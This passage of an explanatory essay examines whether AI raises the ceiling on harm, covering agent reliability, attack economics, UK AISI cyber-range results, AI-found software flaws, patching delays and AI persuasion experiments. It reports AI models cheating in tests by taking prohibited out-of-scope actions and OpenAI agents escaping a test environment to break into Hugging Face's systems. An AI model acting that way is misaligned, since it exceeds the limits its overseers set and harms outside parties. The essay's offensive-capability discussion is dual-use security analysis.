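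Steady decay is still a reasonable first approximation. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes for the decline in success across 36 combinations of model and task. A geometric decline, in which each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failing. Tests on shorter tasks would not reveal that limit.

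The largest body of evidence comes from METR, a research group that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the system completes in half its attempts. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task takes a person. If so, its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) had estimated the 80% horizons at a sixth to a quarter of the 50% ones, so the agents were less reliable on tasks of moderate length than they would be with a constant failure rate.

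In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate stays constant during a task. The analyst Gus Hamilton had found that it seemed to fall for every model he examined. If it does fall, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-rate formula predicts, and worse on short ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same pattern can appear even if no agent's failure rate ever falls. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time on half of all tasks, and 90% of the time on the other half. Then 62% of attempts fail in the first 32 steps, but only 31% of the remaining attempts fail in the next 32, because nearly all of them are on the easier tasks. An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to a particular attack, which might be of either type.

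High reliability is especially hard to estimate. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Someone planning an attack that allows only one attempt would need to know that length.

### Trying again

A 3.4% success rate can offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. By the same formula as for pass@*k*, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation holds only if the failures go unnoticed and share no cause.

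Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that when attempts at the same problem do share causes, the formula gives an upper limit, and the real chance is lower. How much lower depends on where the average comes from. All three cases in this table have an average success rate of 3.4%:

| How the average arises | 100 attempts at one target | One attempt at each of 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
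| Every target is equally hard | 97% | 97% |
| Half the targets are impossible, and attempts at the others succeed 6.8% of the time | 50% | 97% |
| 3.4% of targets always fall, and the rest never do | 3.4% | 97% |

Repetition therefore helps a thief who will rob anyone much more than it helps a spy who needs one particular file. Even the thief benefits less if all the targets use the same security product and the AI system can't get past it.

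Tests on ordinary software work suggest that shared causes of failure are common. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-programming tasks on its first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. Independent attempts with the same initial success rate would have solved about 22 within three. The second attempt added six tasks, nearly as many as an independent attempt would have, but the third added only one.

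The METR data show the same tendency on a larger scale. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Switching to a different AI system may not help much either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested coding agents on chains of 20 requests. When two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 44.6% of the time, compared with 5.4% if the positions of their failures had been unrelated. There were 44 chains that no model completed on its first attempt. With eight attempts each, the models completed 25 of these, but none completed any of the other 19.

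The attacker also needs a verifier to identify which attempt succeeded. If an AI system produces a hundred designs and testing each one is slow or expensive, the attacker may be unable to pick out a good one. Bay and Yearick point out that voting, or choosing the most common answer, is no substitute for a verifier on hard problems, because if the most common answer is wrong, extra attempts only make the wrong choice more certain.

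### When does an attempt pay?

A criminal who wants money has to ask whether an attempt is worth its cost. If an attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *G* when it succeeds, it pays on average when

*pG* > *c*.

If a criminal has a 2% chance of getting $1,000 from a victim, the attempt brings in $20 on average. If it takes $50 of someone's time, the criminal loses $30 on average and has no financial reason to try. If it takes ten cents of computing, the criminal makes $19.90 on average.

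A higher success rate could also make the attack worthwhile. If success pays $1,000, a human who succeeds 6% of the time would expect to make $60 for $50 of work. But AI lowers the cost so much that the success rate hardly matters. At ten cents an attempt, an AI system that succeeded once in a thousand tries would still make an average profit of 90 cents per attempt, even though the person it replaced succeeded 2% of the time, or twenty times as often.

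*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to explain why most people never face a sophisticated attack. In this model, an attack's value is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. If an attack takes $100,000 of expert labour to develop and yields $10 per victim, it needs 10,000 victims to break even, so criminals concentrate on software that millions of people use. If AI cuts the development cost to $1,000, the attack needs only 100 victims, and a booking system used by a few dozen village hotels and their guests may become worth attacking.

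According to Carlini and colleagues, the same shortage of labour has forced attackers to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, and sending the same crude attack to millions of people. Tailoring the attack to each person would have required someone to study every victim. A language model can do that work, so attackers could tailor attacks to millions of people.

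Carlini and colleagues tested the cost of using language models to search about half a million emails, belonging to 150 employees of the failed energy company Enron, for sensitive information. The cheapest models did it for roughly $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. A person spending ten seconds on each email would need about 1,400 hours. An older automatic scanner did a cruder job for $1.50, so the language model is worth using only if the extra material it finds is worth more than the difference in cost.

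*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) gives a similar figure for a research prototype of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. A complete run used about $0.70 of computing. Average ransoms had passed $2 million by 2025 because gangs preferred large victims, but at $0.70 a run, the cost of the AI is no longer a reason to ignore a small victim such as a dentist's surgery. That figure covers only the language model, and a gang still has to negotiate, collect the money and hide it.

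None of this requires expert skill from the AI. Carlini and colleagues assumed in 2025 that language models were worse than expert hackers, and their argument still held. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), Zhuo, Ding and colleagues likewise argue that AI agents can be effective attackers without being experts, because cybercriminals already expect to fail often and need only a few successes.

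Zhuo and colleagues also consider the objection that attackers may avoid AI because real attacks require stealth and reliability. They reply that criminals have adopted unreliable tools before, such as early phishing kits (ready-made packages for tricking people into giving up passwords), because the tools were still profitable at scale. This is a good answer for criminals who can fail against most of their targets and still profit, but it doesn't help an intelligence service whose operation might be ruined by a single clumsy attempt.

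The gain *G* may also shrink as attacks become common. People who receive convincing personal appeals every day will probably trust them less, and defenders can use the same cheap computing to screen them. The calculation shows why the first attackers would profit, but not how profitable the attacks would remain.

### Steps that AI doesn't speed up

If AI makes 90% of the work in an attack instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole attack is at most ten times faster. In general, if a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

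1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With *f* at 0.9, making the work ten times faster speeds up the attack 5.3 times, and making it infinitely fast speeds it up 10 times. Once AI has done this, an even cleverer system gains the attacker nothing unless it also helps with the remaining tenth.

The limit applies to how long each attack takes. An attacker might still run a thousand slow attacks at once if the slow step only requires waiting. If the step requires a scarce person or machine, that scarcity also limits the number of attacks.

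*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real operation that split its work in this way. The paper covers scams in which fraudsters win a victim's affection over weeks of messages and then talk the victim into a fake investment. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and built trust through text conversations, work the researchers judged ready for automation. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

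If AI did all the conversation work, about 39 people, roughly an eighth of the staff, could run the same number of scams. But the gangs would not defraud more victims unless those 39 had spare time or hired help. The gangs might also save less money than the cut in staff implies, because many of the people writing the messages are trafficking victims working under threat, who probably account for much less than 87% of the wage bill. Automation would also let the gangs give up the crowded compounds that expose them to police raids.

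The most useful question about an attack is which step is expensive or difficult now. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried to answer it for cyberattacks by using records of real incidents and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They then chose tests of AI for the costly stages. They argue that the main risk is that AI could drastically cut the cost of steps that used to need rare expertise or a lot of time. Cutting the cost of writing a fraudulent email from a cent to a tenth of a cent changes very little if each successful fraud still takes a week of skilled work.

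Difficult steps limit an attack's chance of success as well as its speed. If one step works 5% of the time and AI makes every other step certain to work, the attack still works at most 5% of the time.

### Defenders, materials and intent

A burglar who tries a hundred doors on one street will probably meet a neighbour before finding an unlocked one. To put this into the repetition model, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that defenders notice each failure with probability *d*, and that they shut the attacker out for good once they notice. The chance of succeeding before they do is

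*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

for an attacker who is willing to keep trying. When *p* is 3.4%, noticing one failure in ten is enough to reduce the attacker's chance to 26%. If defenders notice half the failures, it falls to 7%. Good detection can therefore protect a target that would fall to a patient attacker, even if no single defence is especially strong. It can't help when attackers practise on their own copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures.

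The risk of arrest also affects whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose the criminal with the $20 expected gain would regard arrest as a loss of $100,000. A one-in-5,000 chance of arrest per attempt would cancel that gain, however cheap the computing is. This risk is a weaker deterrent for a gang in a country whose police leave it alone than for someone who can be arrested.

Other obstacles have nothing to do with skill or cost. An attacker may need a substance that suppliers won't sell, or access to a guarded building. Sandbrink gives the example of turning a digital design into a physical object, and recommends strict checks by the companies that make synthetic DNA, because a design can't cause harm until someone makes it. Better engineering advice alone doesn't get around such controls, though a very persuasive AI system might talk someone into handing over what the attacker needs.

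Many capable people also have no wish to cause harm. Sandbrink thinks a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen is unlikely, partly because very few people have a motive for one. But he adds that if AI makes a difficult project seem achievable, more groups may attempt it. The estimate of one willing person in a million might then be too low, because it dates from a time when most people assumed they would fail.

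If a shortage of labour or money is preventing an attack, an AI system can make it feasible without surpassing the best expert in quality. But an attack that depends on a material nobody will supply, or on a hundred failures going unnoticed, can remain infeasible even after AI has surpassed every expert.

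## What has been shown in hacking?

Hacking needs no scarce materials, and attackers can rehearse much of it unseen. So if greater AI skill makes new attacks feasible in any field, it should do so early in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI systems since 2023. In April 2026 AISI wrote that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

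### A weakly defended network

AISI's longest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack and defence. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first looking around to controlling the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

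Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts in April and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) adds the results from May:

| Range | Model | Month | Complete attacks |
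|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | May | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview did better in May than in April, but with only ten attempts, a gap this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if its true success rate had stayed the same.

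These results do not exceed what people can do. AISI built the route through The Last Ones, and the 20-hour figure is an estimate that assumes an expert would reach the end. As with the FrontierMath questions, somebody already knows the answer, so the test can show that a model is faster or cheaper than people, but not that it has found something they couldn't. An expert who takes 20 hours but nearly always finishes might also be more useful to an attacker than a model that fails most of the time.

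Models perform better when they can use more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power added roughly the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no plateau. Failing with little computing power is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

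AISI also tracks models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks, much as METR does on software tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling every year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this trend. Both solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set, so AISI could no longer measure their limit properly.

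Models may also succeed on some tests by breaking the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least occasionally, by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. Cheating makes a score a less reliable measure of the intended skill, but a real attacker has no reason to care how a model gets in.

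The Last Ones range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### A hardened network

AISI designed its next big test to answer that question. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers planned it around likely threats and did not plant a route for the attacker. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design.

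The network has separate parts for office work, administration and research, so someone who controls the office computers does not automatically control the research ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems without human help, internet access or hints.

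GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but both of the newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

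The five hours cited in many headlines was the time of the fastest run, not a typical one. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slowest successful run took nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore*. The costs are based on OpenAI's list prices and exclude the computers that ran the simulated network and the system that monitored the models.

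Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence of reliability, at least on this network. The true success rate is probably above 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5% of the time. The improvement from one generation to the next was also large. GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier achieved the best result on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but its near-perfect score on the easier range did not indicate whether it or its successor would solve the harder one.

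The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's researchers also saw behaviour they had not seen before on their ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when existing ones didn't work.

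### How much easier was it than a real attack?

A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into a computer on the outside. AISI describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The test therefore shows that the models can extend an intrusion but not that they can begin one. Real attackers often get a similar foothold by tricking an employee, so the mistake matters less for a large company than for a small, careful one. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

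Several other conditions favoured the models:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so members of the public would not get the same help from the released model.
- One group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- Nobody, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them.

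The network was also small, and it had no cloud services or real users. A real company could be easier or harder to attack. It offers more places to hide and more forgotten old machines to exploit, but its cloud provider may have better security staff than the company could hire. The test stopped once a model had the credential, so it did not measure whether the model could steal data or damage anything.

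The absence of defenders is probably the most important limitation. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed most of a day, which would give a competent security team time to notice something. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had perfect average scores on individual tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily conflict with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two organisations used different targets.

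Defenders may also be able to exploit AI attackers' habits. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton used false signals to lead autonomous attackers away from real systems, reducing their success by more than 95%. The company was testing methods it sells, and attackers who knew about the decoys might train their systems to ignore them. Still, an attacker that follows every promising clue seems easier to mislead than a suspicious human.

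AISI thinks it has underestimated the models in other respects. It described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human giving directions could all improve the results.

### Did the models beat human experts?

The nearest thing to a human baseline for Zero Energy is the design review, in which experts examined the plans and did not find a complete route to the goal. The models found one repeatedly. This is some evidence that the models exceeded those experts, but reviewing a design is a different task from attacking a working network, where someone might quickly find a flaw they had missed in the plans. The reviewers also missed the set-up mistake, so their failure to find a route may be a poor guide to how well a determined team of attackers would do.

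Press reports often made another poor comparison, between the five months it took to build the range and the five hours it took to break in. Building a network usually takes longer than breaking into it, whether the attacker is a human or an AI. A fair test would give a strong human team the same network, starting point and tools, and several days to work.

The evidence on cost is clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costs the same as about 100 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour. Even a brilliant team is unlikely to break into an unfamiliar hardened network that quickly. The model is therefore very plausibly cheaper than the best humans at this task, and plausibly faster. Superhuman quality remains unproven, because a good team might find the same route given a few weeks.

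The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the pace of progress changes every organisation's risk calculation. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes him as saying that the test gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

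But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Zero Energy may be better protected than many of them. He advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the highest level on its own cyber risk scale, and AISI said its results supported that decision.

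### Finding unknown flaws

Breaking into a network often depends on flaws in its software. The most valuable are "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days, some decades old. The company withheld the model from the public but gave software makers access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws first.

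A software flaw may survive for decades because of a lack of attention more than a lack of human ability, like an Erdős problem that few people have worked on. In 2014 the programmer Stéphane Chazelas discovered Shellshock, a serious flaw that had been in a very widely used program for about 25 years. Other experts understood it immediately once he pointed it out. The number of flaws Mythos Preview found is therefore better evidence of superhuman performance than their age. It is evidence of superhuman scale, since no human team could read so much code so closely.

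Some security researchers objected that much smaller models could reproduce findings like these when given hints about where to look. If so, the flaws can't have been very hard to recognise, but searching for them may be most of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises the flaw 90% of the time when it is given that section. If the model also raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound sections, running it on the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms and probably the one real flaw.

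Like a hint, a good verifier removes the 500 false alarms. An attacker who can automatically check whether each reported flaw really makes the program misbehave might therefore succeed with the small model. The objection is a reason to doubt that only the largest models are dangerous, but not to think the danger is small.

In a subtler example, a model that AISI was using for defence found a way for an ordinary user of a cloud computing system to reach other users' work and data. The route combined five steps. AISI reports that its engineers could follow it but considered it unintuitive and unlikely to come up in routine review. Finding it cost under £150. This exceeds what people would normally have done, which is a lower standard than the best they could have done given a month.

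Turning a known flaw into a working attack is easier, because the public description gives a hint. In Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), AI agents produced working demonstrations for 2,183 of 3,029 published flaws, or 72%. The median success took 11 minutes and cost $2.83. Quantro says a skilled researcher would typically need days or weeks, but this is its own comparison, and it sells security products. Loginsoft, the firm that checked the findings, had also helped with the study. A demonstration also falls short of a usable attack, which must work on a victim's particular system.

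Even with those reservations, the study supports the earlier argument about costs. Of the flaws the agents could exploit, 73% had a low score on a standard measure of how likely attackers are to use them, and many security teams postpone fixing such flaws. The measure reflects which flaws human attackers have found worth their time, but at $2.83 each, many more are worth trying.

A flaw in encryption itself would be much more serious. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Cloudflare and other companies jointly warned that advances in AI could undermine the encryption that protects the internet. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports that the US National Security Agency had also described recent discoveries by AI companies as a significant threat to cryptographic systems. Specialists, including some of the world's best mathematicians, have had strong incentives to break the main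 encryption systems and have tried for decades, so a practical break found by AI would be some of the clearest evidence yet that AI can raise the harm ceiling. These warnings are weaker evidence, because the companies and the agency may be acting early on results that never lead to a practical attack.

### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test with their safeguards off escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found real skill alongside pointless repetition and poor concealment, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*.

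Criminal and state use is harder to measure. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed that attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and some of its online services were down for days. He also said the country had seen more cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months. The increase fits the argument that cheap AI makes more attacks worthwhile, but a rise in one month could have other causes, such as one busy group or a change in what organisations report. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed years of underinvestment for leaving old weaknesses in place.

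None of this shows that any attack has exceeded what the best human hackers could do. An attack may be called "AI-assisted" whether an agent ran the entire operation or a criminal only used a chatbot to correct his spelling. To show that AI had raised the harm ceiling, investigators would need to identify a step that no available expert could have done, or show that there were more simultaneous attacks than any human workforce could have carried out.

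### Finding and fixing flaws first

Defenders can use the same skills. They usually have the source code, can test a program before anyone else sees it, and can permanently repair the flaws they find.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, seven teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws automatically. The organisers planted 70 flaws for them to find. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, the teams together found 54 of these (77%) and repaired 43, at about $152 per repair. They had found 37% of the planted flaws in the previous year's semi-final. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

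The results are encouraging, especially compared with DARPA's 2016 contest, in which the winning program did badly against human experts. But the total combines all the systems' results, so it overstates how well any one system did, and 27 of the 70 planted flaws remained unrepaired. That is acceptable for a defender if attackers would also miss those 27, but an attacker with a better model might find them. The newer contest is also more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better at both finding and repairing flaws.

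Finding more flaws doesn't help if nobody has time to deal with the reports. Many important programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to check each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with all three, but a volunteer who receives a hundred plausible reports may still need several days to read them.

### The delay before repairs reach users

A security update protects people only after they install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released an update that fixed a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the update.

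Publishing a repair also reveals to attackers that a flaw exists, and they may build an attack before companies install the repair. Suppose attackers take 14 days to turn a published repair into a working attack. A company that installs repairs after 10 days is never exposed, and one that takes 30 days is exposed for 16. If AI reduces the attackers' time to a few minutes, the first company is exposed for about 10 days and the second for about 30. The slow company's exposure nearly doubles, but the bigger change is for the fairly careful company, which used to be safe.

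The NCSC therefore advises organisations to install security fixes within hours instead of days on systems that must stay connected to the internet. This is hard because a hospital can't restart its scanners during an operation, and a factory may depend on a machine whose maker went bankrupt years ago. For old systems that nobody can fix or monitor, the NCSC advises organisations to disconnect or replace them, and to assume until then that intruders may already be inside.

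The move to quantum-resistant encryption shows how slow the process can be. The NCSC estimates that about 70% of British internet traffic already has protection designed to withstand quantum computers. But it wants the rest of the transition, which involves the internal networks of some very large organisations, to finish by January 2031. AI could help rewrite the software quickly, but it couldn't make thousands of organisations find, test and replace every affected device at the same speed.

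### Software with a proof

Most testing looks for flaws and can't show that none remain, but formal verification can do so within limits. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do, then produce a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that the code always meets it. For any attack that depends on violating the specification, the required level *r* is then higher than the task ceiling *c*, so a more intelligent attacker has no advantage, just as no chess player can checkmate with a lone king.

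Researchers in Australia completed such a proof in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. In a later DARPA project, expert attackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not break out of it, because seL4 kept the parts separate. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues used random programs to search for errors in compilers, which translate code into instructions for a processor. They found errors in every compiler, but the errors in CompCert, which has a formal proof, were all outside the part that the proof covered.

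The main obstacle to proving software correct has been labour. The seL4 core had about 8,700 lines of code. Its proof ran to about 200,000 lines, and the whole project took about 20 person-years. A modern web browser has tens of millions of lines of code. But AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, and proofs about software need many of the same skills. If AI systems become good at these too, verifying software could take far less human labour. This may be defenders' best reason for long-term optimism.

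A proof still leaves attackers several ways in. It assumes that the processor works as described, and in 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors could leak secrets through differences in timing. It can't stop an employee from giving away a password, or an engineer from setting up a router badly, as happened in Zero Energy. The specification may also be wrong, so the computer may have checked something slightly different from what people intended, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code.

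### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

In 2019 the researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that growing investment in finding flaws might help attackers at first and defenders later. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *x*, independently of each other. Defenders repair all the flaws they find. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is then

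100 × *x*(1 − *x*),

and the probability that they have at least one is

1 − (1 − *x*(1 − *x*))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected number of usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As the share of flaws that each side finds rises from 10% to 50%, attackers have more flaws to choose from. Beyond 50% they have fewer, but an attacker who needs only one is hardly affected until defenders find nearly all of them. The model supports both the optimists, who expect AI to make software much safer in the end, and the pessimists, who expect a dangerous period first.

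AI's results in hacking depend heavily on whether the flaws in a program ever run out. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found little evidence that finding flaws noticeably reduced the number left. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously, and found that people were reporting flaws in its original code less and less often. Both studies may be right about the software they examined. OpenBSD's developers are careful about what they add, whereas many companies release new code, with new flaws, every week. AI that writes code quickly could add new flaws while other AI finds and removes existing ones.

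The other important assumption is that the two sides search independently. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-days and estimated that other people discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. A Harvard study of different software that same year estimated 15% to 20%. On either estimate, most flaws that an attacker kept secret would still have been usable a year later, so defenders could not count on finding them.

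AI might change this, because even different AI systems often fail in the same places. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and whoever searches first will have a large advantage. A software maker that checks its code with the best available model before release might leave very few flaws for an attacker with the same model to find.

Programmes such as Project Glasswing give defenders early access to AI models, but the advantage lasts only until attackers have equally good ones. Attackers could, for example, use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of safeguards. AISI found that leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027,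 which would give defenders perhaps a year to find the flaws that Astra can find, repair them and persuade everyone to install the updates.

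## Can AI out-persuade and impersonate people better than any human?

An attacker who can't get past a company's software may still be able to talk an employee into letting him in. To do that, he has to persuade people, impersonate someone they trust, or both.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compare AI directly with some very good human persuaders. Their four experiments were preregistered (the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data) and included 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations.

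### AI against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the participants' change in agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

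| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Best of 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least semi-finalists in major competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

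The humans had a financial incentive to try hard. The top four in each of the three skilled groups won between £250 and £1,000, and the debaters and selected laypeople also earned about £8 per conversation, depending on how they did relative to the AI. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose which issues everyone would argue about. The AI still had a clear lead over them (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1 points). Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

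An average could hide a few brilliant individuals, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates (for 275 people, since 43 debaters took part twice) was above the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. This is less decisive than it sounds, because each estimate rests on only about 13 conversations and the method pulls it towards the group's average to avoid mistaking luck for skill. Without that adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI's, but chance would produce about 16 if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. The data therefore contain no sign of a human who could beat the AI, though experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than these groups.

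The rules also slowed the humans down by barring them from pasting in text or typing before their partner had replied. A real campaign office would have its best paragraphs ready. So the AI was superhuman in a fairly narrow sense. It changed strangers' opinions more in one text conversation than people did when they had to write every message on the spot.

### Coaching and a speed limit

Professional Go players improved after AI beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether debaters could do the same. In two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters used a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be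 due to chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

The researchers then tried slowing the AI down. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. They limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared:

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay | Exchanges | Effect compared with the full-speed AI |
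|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 6.5 | – |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | −4.2 points |
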